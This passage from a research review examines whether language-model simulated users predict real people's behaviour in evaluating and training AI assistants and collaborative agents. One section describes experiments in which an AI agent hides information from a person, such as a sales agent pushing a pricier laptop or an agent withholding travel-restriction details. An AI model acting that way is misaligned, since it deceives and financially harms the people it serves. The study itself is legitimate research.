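The agent scored 6 points higher with people than with simulated users, although agents usually score higher with simulated users. Over 100 tasks, a difference that small could easily be chance. The close match is less surprising than it would be in customer service, because the person only had to look something up and reply as a respectful colleague, and GPT-4-turbo still played everyone else.

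*SimulatorArena* (2025) covers two tasks that are more interactive, mathematics tutoring and document writing, using 909 conversations between people and language models. Simulated users given a profile of a person's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. That is high enough to separate good assistants from bad ones, but simulated users may still rank similar assistants in the wrong order.

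In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that watch a user cook, tidy a flat or change phone settings and give advice along the way. The simulated user has to act as well as talk, and its prompt sets its skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. Because a strong model might make few mistakes on its own, the software also takes control at set moments and makes the simulated user forget a step or use a wrong ingredient.

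Zheng and colleagues had each of 45 people cook in the simulator with three assistants and then rank them. The benchmark's quality score, which comes from two language models acting as judges, matched people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants, against 50% expected by chance. This result supports the judges' scores more directly than the simulated users.

Simulated users behaved much like real people on two measures but not on a third. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.98 for how requests for guidance varied with a person's tolerance for interruptions, and 0.88 for how disagreement varied with trust. They scored only 0.05 for how often they spoke, because they talked far more than people. The researchers suggest that this happened because the software repeatedly prompted the model to decide whether to speak. An assistant that relies on users to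 describe their problems would therefore look better in this simulation than in a real kitchen.

### Training an assistant with simulated users

Training is a harder test, because an assistant can learn habits that suit only the simulated user. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small Llama model with GPT-4o-mini as the user. For each possible reply $m$, they simulated the next few turns of the conversation and rewarded the reply for how well things went:

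$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h, m, f)\right]$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $R$ combines success at the task, brevity and how engaging the exchange was. A clarifying question earns little in the turn when the assistant asks it, but it can earn a lot under this rule if the user's answer leads to a better document.

In simulated document writing, training raised the best version's interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100. The researchers then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Training therefore helped with real people as well as simulated ones, but the two sets of measures are too different to compare the size of the benefit.

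Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was an ordinary model told to play a person. Another was the same model, trained further on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistants won the following shares of comparisons.

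| Comparison | Share won |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the model of real messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the model of real messages, against the one trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% |

The first assistant had earned higher rewards during training, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. Suh and colleagues found an easy-to-check warning sign of this problem. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when paired with the model of real messages, while the assistant trained with that model also did well with the role-playing models.

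The two training studies differ in their tasks, rewards and starting models, so no single explanation accounts for their results. Wu and colleagues may have mainly taught their assistant to ask useful questions, which helps almost anyone with a vague idea for a document, whereas learning to respond to one model's tidy messages helps much less with other users.

Suh and colleagues' success with real messages also seems to conflict with the low index values of the four specialised models in Zhou and colleagues' study. Suh and colleagues followed the training method of one of the four, UserLM-8B. But they used their model for open-ended chat, where there are no detailed instructions to follow. In tau-bench, UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the user.

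### Whether simulated users push back

A simulated user may push back as often as people do, but for different reasons. Pushing back means doubting or rejecting what the assistant said, or insisting on one's own position. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Huang had language models write the user's next message and compared it with the real one.

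| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when the assistant disagreed. Its pushback depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed the user's view, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if another language model judged the view correct and 58% of the time if it judged the view wrong. Real people pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

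The two larger Claude models reacted to disagreement more like people do, but they pushed back at least twice as often as people did. These results come from only 200 conversations, but they suggest that simulated users are not always too cooperative. The same kind of model that politely accepts a booking error may argue about physics, perhaps because it has learned physics but a wrong booking doesn't affect it.

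The result for Luna is less certain than it appears in the table. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the question, which Huang did not count as pushback. But in about half of these replies, Luna was insisting on the same point. Counting them would reduce the difference between Luna and real people from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. Language models also did all the labelling, and one alternative judge found almost no difference in a sample of 100 conversations.

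Showing Luna examples of real replies to similar messages didn't help. Another prompt told it to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This brought its overall sensitivity to disagreement close to people's, but it still disputed about half of the challenges judged wrong.

### Why a more capable model may be a worse imitation

More capable models have not reliably been better at simulating users. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the index rose with general ability only in the GPT family, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the smaller, older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. Suh and colleagues found that using a larger model to role-play users didn't produce a better assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

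Language models can imitate users poorly partly because developers train them to be helpful assistants. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) describes the results as "superhuman" knowledge and too little of the variety found among real people. A good assistant gives complete information and corrects mistakes, but customers often don't, so the skills that improve the assistant can make the imitation worse.

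A model that predicts the typical user well can also miss other kinds of users. Suppose 70% of customers leave out their order number and 30% include it. A simulated user that always writes the most likely opening will always leave it out. It will correctly predict 70% of customers, compared with 58% for one that includes the number 30% of the time, but the agent will never encounter a customer who includes the number.

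In a physical task, a capable user may need less help. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, the same untrained assistant completed 33% of the cooking tasks in time with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the user and 64% in a separate experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash. This 31-point difference is more than three times the 9-point difference in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

A model still needs some ability to stand in for a user, since one that loses track of the customer's goal can't test an agent properly. Once it can follow the instruction, making it more capable may not make it behave more like a person unless developers also train it on what people do.

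The evidence about customer service comes from older models. Zhou and colleagues' newest simulated users included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, and Seshadri and colleagues' included Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies with models from late 2026 cover chat, cooking and file creation, and none repeats the tau-bench comparison with people. They show that newer models still differ from people, but they don't show whether the newest simulated customers still raise an agent's success rate by as much as 14 points.

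## Whether simulated experiments find the same causes as human ones

A developer who wants to know whether a change improves an agent may not need an accurate success rate. Suppose simulated customers overstate the success rates of both the old and new versions by 14 points, the largest overstatement by any simulated customer on tau-bench. The error cancels out when the developer subtracts one rate from the other.

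Say that people score $H_0$ with the old version and $H_1$ with the new one, and that the simulation overstates these scores by $e_0$ and $e_1$. The simulated effect of the change is then

$$(H_1 + e_1) - (H_0 + e_0) = (H_1 - H_0) + (e_1 - e_0)$$

This defence of simulation works if the two errors are about equal. If they are unequal, a simulation can still show the correct direction of an effect, as it did in the pursuit game with misaligned robots, provided the difference between the errors is smaller than the real effect. Simulations are therefore more likely to miss or reverse small improvements than large ones.

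In this invented example, a customer-service agent starts asking a clarifying question before it acts.

| Success rate | Old agent | New agent | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Simulation A | 65% | 75% | +10 points |
| Simulation B | 65% | 62% | −3 points |

Simulation A's scores are 15 points too high for both agents, so the difference between them is correct. Simulation B's scores are 15 points too high for the old agent but only 2 points too high for the new one, perhaps because its simulated customers give every detail in their first message and the new agent's question wastes a turn. B's scores are closer to people's on average, but a developer who relied on them would drop a useful change.

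In Huang's study of pushback, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol's level of pushback was about 16 points above the human level on average, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Luna. But unlike Luna, Sol pushed back more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, as people do.

### People and their simulated twins

The best support for the defence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them without knowing which was which. One chatbot was an ordinary Llama model, two were versions trained further on people's preferences, and one received a description of the user in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using a profile that included the person's own account of their values. These simulated twins held new conversations with the same four chatbots and ranked them.

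The twins and the people preferred chatbots with much the same traits. Among people, each extra point for sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with 18% higher odds of ranking the chatbot first, and each extra point for specificity with 33% higher odds. The twins' results did not differ significantly from people's on these two traits, or on length and stating clear opinions. They differed only on acting like a friend, which was associated with 12% higher odds among people but slightly lower odds among the twins.

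These slopes were similar for the twins and for people, even though the levels differed. The twins flattered the chatbots more than people did, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy compared with 1.2. The chatbots also gave the twins more specific and more opinionated replies than they gave people.

The twins' overall ranking of the four chatbots matched the human ranking, but they were poor at predicting individuals. They picked their own person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings agreed with their first choice 69% of the time.

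Kirk and colleagues also found that the twins favored whichever chatbot came first in their instructions. The twins ranked the first chatbot best in 45% of trials and the last one best in 7%, while people had only a slight preference for the last position. The twins' bias cancelled out only because the researchers shuffled the order. If they had always listed the new model first, it would have had a large advantage with the twins and none with people.

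The similar slopes don't prove that the twins respond to changes as people do, because the researchers never varied sycophancy by itself. Effects that build up during a conversation may also differ. When a person became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but when a twin did, the chatbot became less flattering.

### Negotiating with an AI that has its own goals

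Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared causes more directly in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* by varying features of the AI. They ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both the AI agent and the person, then had 290 people take the human role in the same five scenarios.

In two of the scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager, and each side earns points for the terms it gets. In the high-stakes version, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. In the low-stakes version, the candidate cares less about the date than the manager does. If the job starts in August instead of June, the candidate loses 800 points and the manager gains 2,400. Both can gain if the candidate accepts August in return for $5,000 more in salary, which transfers 1,500 points from the manager to the candidate.

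In the other three scenarios, the AI has a reason to hide something. A sales agent knows that a mid-priced laptop suits the customer but wants to sell a more expensive one. Another agent knows that travel restrictions are stricter than the public has heard, and wants to prevent panic. A third tries to connect an entrepreneur with someone whose interests don't match.

Cohen and colleagues made the simulated people high or low in extraversion and agreeableness. They either gave the AI high levels of warmth, expertise, adaptability, theory of mind and transparency, or lowered one of the five. A highly transparent AI sometimes showed the other side its private reasoning. In the human study, they could still assign the AI's features, but they had to measure people's personalities with a questionnaire.

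To estimate causes, they used software that searches for a network of arrows between the varied features and the outcomes, which ranged from negotiation points to emotional language. In its usual linear form, each measure $x_j$ is

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i + \varepsilon_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is how much $x_j$ changes when $x_i$ rises by one unit and its other causes stay the same, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever the network leaves unexplained. The arrows may not form a loop. The researchers highlighted weights larger than 0.1 in either direction.

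These are some of the main effects on negotiation points and on a language model's ratings of the conversations.

| Scenario | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes negotiation | Extraversion raised points and agreeableness lowered them | Transparency lowered points and extraversion raised them |
| Low-stakes negotiation | Agreeableness lowered points | Transparency and extraversion raised points |
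| Laptop sale | Transparency lowered ratings for truthfulness and financial benefit | Transparency raised both ratings |

In the simulated negotiations, personality mattered far more than the AI's features, which had little effect. In the simulated laptop sale, transparency (showing the AI's reasoning) had the strongest effects. With real people, the AI's features mattered much more than personality, and transparency mattered most in all five scenarios. A developer who relied on the simulated negotiations would have concluded that transparency hardly affects the outcome. In the laptop sale, the developer would have expected the opposite of what happened with people.

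The results also depended on who rated the AI. In the laptop sale with real people, the language model rated the transparent AI as more truthful, but the customers rated it as less truthful. Customers who can read that the AI is trying to sell them a more expensive laptop may trust it less for disclosing this. A simulation that used only the language model's ratings would miss this, even if its simulated customers behaved exactly like people.

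The results with people are less certain than the simulated ones. The researchers planned for only 13 people per group when comparing high and low transparency in each scenario, and their method doesn't test for statistical significance. With 58 people per scenario, two unrelated measures will have a correlation larger than 0.1 about 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the 400 simulated conversations. Small samples inflate the weights in a similar way, although the weights are not correlations. But this should have inflated the weights for personality too, so it doesn't easily explain why transparency ranked first in every scenario.

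Agreeableness may have had a weak effect among people because few participants were disagreeable. Of the 290 people, 265 scored high on agreeableness, and only four of the 58 in the high-stakes negotiation scored low. Comparing 54 people with four gives about twice the margin of error of comparing two groups of 29. Extraversion is a better test because the split was more even, with 118 people scoring high and 172 low. In the high-stakes negotiation, it had moderate to strong effects on people too. The study is therefore better evidence that simulation underestimates the effect of transparency than that it overestimates the effect of personality.

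### How the error can differ between conditions

Personality probably has strong effects in simulation partly because the model exaggerates its assigned traits. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the instructions for an introverted candidate include the line "may struggle with collaboration". A model that follows them will negotiate accordingly, whereas a real introvert may bargain hard when $20,000 is at stake. The measured effect of introversion then partly reflects how well the model follows instructions.

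Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, found the same pattern in arguments between a buyer and a seller over a sports jersey. In 248 conversations between people, none of the five personality traits measured significantly predicted how good a deal someone got. When three language models simulated the argument using similar personality profiles, more agreeable simulated participants got significantly worse deals in all three. The set-up may partly explain this, since the researchers made agreeable simulated participants put more weight on receiving an apology, based on a pattern in the human data.

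An assigned trait can also change unrelated behaviour. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated user's appetite for risk and found that its choice of phone-case colour changed too. When they stated that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, the choice still shifted in 38% to 76% of 477 test settings, depending on the model. In a simulated investment task, adding colour labels to fund brochures changed the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points, although the funds' returns were the same. A simulated job candidate assigned an "agreeable" personality might likewise become less ambitious or more cautious.

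Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing the AI can also change the simulated user. In their example, two health coaches, one technical and one more general, each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model simulating him fills in whatever the description leaves out, so he may be a serious athlete with the technical coach and less active with the general one.

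If $R(a, x)$ is the rating that a user of type $x$ gives coach $a$, the average rating is

$$\bar{R}(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,R(a, x)$$

In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the mix of types, $P(x \mid a)$, about the same for both coaches, but in a simulation the mix may differ. Suppose that athletes rate either coach 6 out of 10 and less active people rate either coach 8. If 80% of the technical coach's simulated users turn out to be athletes, compared with 20% of the general coach's, the average ratings are 6.4 for the technical coach and 7.6 for the general coach. The general coach seems better by 1.2 points, even though each type of user rates the two equally.

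Lin and colleagues test for this drift by asking simulated users about things the AI could not have changed, such as their race or political party. They used the test in opinion surveys and in conversations where an AI praised or criticized a book or film. The answers often varied with what the simulated user had just read or heard, though some models showed little drift in the film conversations.

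The researchers then fixed more of each user's characteristics in advance. Details related to the task reduced the drift for many models, while general ones such as income and region sometimes increased it. The estimated effects changed when the researchers added the first details, then settled as they added more. This suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, though the final ones may still contain errors.

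### Published human effects in simulation

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, checked simulated effects against a wider range of human findings. They rebuilt 12 published experiments on judgment, bargaining and social behaviour, and scored 45 hypotheses that later human studies had supported. They used ten language models and four kinds of instruction, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and instruction.

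When people had shown an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Of the simulated effects that went in the right direction and could be compared in size, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human estimate. If the effects that could be compared are typical, fewer than one in four of these simulated results had both the right direction and roughly the right size.

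In one experiment, people preferred a certain outcome when the wording stressed gains and a gamble when it stressed losses. The models' answers often favored the certain outcome under both wordings. In another, students rated their peers as more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves, by an average of 1.71 points. The typical simulated gap was in the same direction but only 0.63 points.

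Some of the mismatches in effect size may come from inaccurate human estimates. One of the original experiments found that people offer a partner more money when the partner can reject the split, with an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations. Two of three later human studies found an effect of about 0.4, so a simulation that matched them would be counted as producing less than half the human effect. But simulations overestimated effects more often than they underestimated them, so inflated original estimates can't explain most of the mismatches.

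Changing the instructions didn't reliably improve agreement with human results. Telling a model to act as a human participant noticeably improved agreement for 15 hypotheses and worsened it for another 15. Adding a life story to a demographic description made no difference on average. Liu and colleagues' figures show that each simulated effect needs its own evidence, even when the same model has reproduced other effects. They aren't an estimate of how often tests of AI agents fail, because none of the 12 experiments varied an AI teammate.

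### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

Checking whether simulated answers resemble people's is easier than checking whether simulated effects are right, because it needs no experiment. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether the easier check can replace the harder one. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change, such as a message about scientific consensus, or none. Three small language models used each person's profile to predict their belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to do a task that paid for planting trees.

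The table compares the models with two standard regressions that had learned from human answers. Errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Error in individual answers | Error in the effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as accurate as the regressions on individual answers, but their errors on effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (correlation 0.10), so accurate simulated answers in a country were little indication that the simulated effects there were accurate.

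Making simulated answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added real answers from similar people to the prompt, all three models predicted individuals' answers better. But the error in effects rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. It reduced the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations but didn't consistently improve individual answers. A developer who chose the prompt with the more realistic answers would therefore have got less accurate effects.

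Li and Ji suggest that the models infer people's behaviour too directly from their beliefs. The correlation between belief and tree planting was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A message that changes someone's mind may therefore change a simulated person's behaviour much more than a real person's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that gave the most accurate effects raised the correlation further, to 0.75.

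## What a direct test of transfer requires

Studies with people usually test which agent is best, and few measure how well the simulated ranking predicted the human one. In a typical example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents and then ranked them. The paper's own agent averaged 476 points, and 48 people ranked it first. GOAT averaged 370 points and GAMMA 356, but fewer people ranked GOAT first (8 against 10), so the order of those two is unclear.

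In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven training methods in cross-play, with human proxies and with 40 people. Their own method, SBC, trains an agent with partners that lose points for entering certain states and so take detours. SBC came first with both proxies and people in all five Overcooked kitchens. The paper's figures also allow a rough comparison of the full rankings for six of the methods.

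| Method | Average cross-play score, five kitchens | Dishes delivered per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| SBC | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T (partner sometimes moves at random) | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

The method with the highest cross-play score also did best with people, but the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.03. Much of the disagreement comes from one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where some methods' scores of nearly 500 dominate the average. Leaving that kitchen out of the cross-play scores raises the correlation to 0.46, although the dish counts still cover all five kitchens. A researcher who chose how to average after seeing the human results could therefore report either almost no agreement or moderate agreement.

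### The lunar lander study

Simmons and colleagues announced a study in October 2026 that would compare the rankings directly. No results had appeared by early December.

In their game, a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. The agent fires the main engine and the person fires the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. The team earns up to 100 points for landing and loses 100 for crashing. It also gains points for approaching the pad steadily and loses some for using fuel.

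The researchers compare four kinds of agent, which differ in their training partners. The first trains with 45 partners that have human-like limits on reaction and perception and need about 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover after each action. The second uses Fictitious Co-Play, and the third trains with a population of skilled agents (PBT). The fourth learns jointly with a single partner, so the two can form private conventions.

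Simmons and colleagues trained ten instances of each kind, because one training run may turn out unusually well or badly. They then ran 96,000 cross-play games with unfamiliar partners. The second column below averages over partners from all four training methods, and the third covers only partners with human-like limits.

| Agent | All partners | Partners with human-like limits |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | 251.7 | 192.9 |
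| Trained with human-like limits | 250.8 | 203.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 244.4 | 182.6 |
| Joint training | 227.7 | 173.5 |

The two columns rank different agents first. The researchers compared the agent trained with human-like limits against each rival, using only partners that neither had trained with. It clearly beat joint training, but its differences from the other two rivals could be due to chance. The cross-play results therefore support only one fairly firm prediction about the order, that joint training comes last, and a random ranking would get that right one time in four.

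In the planned study, 100 people will play 20 games alone, 20 with each kind of agent in random order, and 20 more alone. Each person will meet one instance of each kind, and each instance will play with ten people. The researchers will analyse the scores with a mixed-effects model, which separates differences between agents from differences between people:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_j + u_i + v_{j,k_i} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

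Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s average score with agent kind $j$, $\beta_0$ is the typical score with a reference kind, and $\beta_j$ is how much kind $j$ adds or subtracts. The term $u_i$ is the person's skill, $v_{j,k_i}$ is how good their particular instance is for its kind, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else.

Skill matters a great deal in this game. In a pilot study, 20 people flew alone, and their average scores had a standard deviation of 211 points. If four groups of 25 people each played with a different kind of agent and their scores varied that much, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 117 points, nearly five times the largest gap in the cross-play averages.

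Having everyone play with all four kinds removes most of this problem. Suppose that, after allowing for skill, a person's score with an agent varies by 50 points. With 100 people, the margin of error for a difference between two kinds falls to about 14 points. If instances of the same kind also differ by 15 points, the margin rises to 19. Recruiting more people could not bring it below 13, because the study would still have only ten instances of each kind.

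The planned tests compare the agent trained with human-like limits against each of its three rivals, and the researchers will accept their hypothesis only if the agent beats all three. That result would support their training method but not the accuracy of cross-play, which predicted near ties with two of the rivals. The researchers therefore have little reason to favour a result that makes cross-play look accurate. To test the full ranking, they would also need to compare the rivals with one another.

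### How many agents a ranking needs

Four agents can finish in 24 different orders, so a random ranking matches the human one exactly 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. With more agents, a perfect match quickly becomes less likely, and an imperfect one can also be convincing. The formula for Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is how many places agent $i$ moves between the rankings. The last column shows the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level in the usual two-sided test, which treats a reversed order as equally surprising.

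| Agents | Possible orders | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | Not possible |
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.65 |

With four agents, even a perfect match fails this test, because a perfect match or a perfect reversal occurs by chance 2 times in 24. A perfect match passes only if the test is one-sided, meaning that the researcher decided beforehand to look only for agreement.

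Agents' rankings in simulation and with people can correlate significantly even if the best agent in simulation isn't the best with people. Suppose the agents that rank first to eighth in simulation rank 3rd, 2nd, 1st, 6th, 5th, 4th, 8th and 7th with people. The rank correlation is 0.79, which is significant, but a developer who released the top agent in simulation would have released the one that ranked third with people.

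The result is also imprecise. If a study of eight agents finds a correlation of 0.74, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.95. Such a study can show that a simulation is better than guessing, but not whether it is good enough to replace a test with people.

### Hopeless agents and noisy scores

Adding one very bad agent can make a useless simulation look accurate. In this invented example, the first four agents' scores in simulation are unrelated to their scores with people.

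| Agent | Score in simulation | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 |
| B | 21 | 16 |
| C | 22 | 13 |
| D | 23 | 15 |
| Random player | 2 | 1 |

The correlation is 0 for both scores and ranks when the random player is left out. Adding the random player raises the score correlation to 0.98, because nearly all the variation in scores is then between that player and the other agents. The rank correlation rises only to 0.50, because the random player can rank only one place below the next-worst agent.

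When $n$ agents have a rank correlation of $\rho$, adding one that comes last in both rankings changes it to

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n+2}\,(1-\rho)$$

Adding a fifth agent that ranks last with both test partners and people halves the distance between the rank correlation and a perfect score. The self-play agent had this effect in Wang and colleagues' study. In Coordination Ring, the ranking of five agents with the study's own test partners had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking with people, which a random ranking would equal or beat 1 time in 24. Without the self-play agent, the correlation is 0.80, which a random ranking of four would equal or beat 1 time in 6. Researchers can still include such an agent to check that a simulation detects obvious failures, but they should also report the correlation without it.

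Noise in the human scores has the opposite effect. If the simulated scores contain no noise, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + s^2}}$$

where $\sigma_A$ is how much the agents' true averages with people differ, and $s$ is the typical error in each measured average. Suppose both are 10 points. Even a simulation that predicted the true averages perfectly would then have an expected correlation of only 0.71. In a test with eight agents, it would often miss the 0.74 it needs. Four times as many people would halve the error and raise the expected correlation to 0.89.

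A low correlation can therefore mean that the simulation is wrong or that the human study was too small. Choosing very similar agents makes this problem worse because it shrinks $\sigma_A$ without reducing the error. Wang and colleagues found that two commonly used kitchens barely separated the training methods they compared. Adding recipes or making the cooks interact more often produced larger differences.

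### Fixing the prediction and the conditions

Researchers should choose the simulated ranking before they see the human one. Otherwise they can try several kinds of artificial partner and report the one whose ranking best matches the human ranking. With four agents and five unrelated simulated rankings, there is a 19% chance that at least one matches the human ranking exactly by luck. In the lander study, researchers would have to decide beforehand whether to base the prediction on all the partners or only on those with human-like limits.

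Researchers also need to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a tie. Suppose they treat two agents as equal if the true difference is under 20 points. If the measured difference is 5 points with a margin of error of 19 points, the true difference could be anywhere from −14 to 24, so the result would establish neither a winner nor a tie.

The answer can also depend on the measure used. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 people each worked with one of three agents to herd virtual cows into a circle. The first agent followed a rule taken from human herders, the second had learned by playing with a partner that followed that rule, and the third had trained in self-play. The researchers expected the first to be the most human-like and the third the least, and the agents' own choices and routes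 matched that order overall.

The researchers expected the same order in the people's behaviour, but didn't find it. With three or four cows, people chose targets in much the same way whichever agent they had. With five, people paired with the agent that had learned alongside the human rule behaved less like human pairs than people paired with the rule itself. The self-play group did not differ significantly from either. Whether the prediction held therefore depends on whether the agents' behaviour or the people's is measured.

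The same trained agents should play the same task in simulation and with people. If researchers retrain an agent for the human study, a change in its rank may come from the new training run. Differences in speed, controls or game length can also change its rank. McDonald and Gonzalez released software that helps with this by letting researchers run the same game code for training and in a participant's browser.

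Using the same instances would also allow a second test in the lander study. With 40 instances to compare instead of four kinds, researchers could check whether the instances of each kind that do better in cross-play also do better with people. Pooled across the four kinds, a correlation of about 0.32 or more would be significant. Only ten people play with each instance, so noise would still hide a weak relationship.

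### Practice and the order of partners

People need enough games to learn the task and then adapt to each agent, and they may still be changing how they divide the work after 20 games. In the lander study, 20 games with an agent take just over three minutes. Simmons and colleagues are deliberately studying first encounters, so their ranking may not hold after people have spent an hour with each agent. Comparing the first five games with the last five would give an early sign of whether the ranking is changing.

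Practice also makes the order of partners matter. If people improve by 40 points over a session, an agent that always comes last gains more from its position than the 24 points separating the best and worst agents in cross-play. Random order spreads this advantage across the agents but may leave some imbalance, so Simmons and colleagues will also adjust for when each agent appeared. Kang and colleagues balanced the order across their participants. bin Kamruddin and colleagues gave each person only one agent, randomised the order of the trials, and dropped the first six as practice.

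### How well people agree with one another

A simulation can't be expected to match a human ranking perfectly if a second group of people would rank the agents differently. Researchers can measure how closely two groups agree by splitting the participants at random into halves and correlating the agents' scores between the halves. Zhou and colleagues used separate groups of people on tau-bench to set a similar limit on how well a simulation could be expected to match human results.

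The correlation between the halves is lower than the ceiling itself, because each half has only half the data and both halves are noisy. If the halves correlate at $r$, the highest correlation to expect between a noise-free simulation and the whole group is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

In the earlier example, where the agents' true differences and the error are both 10 points, the halves would correlate at about 0.33, which gives a ceiling of 0.71. A simulation that reached 0.65 would be close to that ceiling. If the halves correlated at 0.90, the ceiling would be 0.97, and the same 0.65 would show that the simulation was missing something about how people play.
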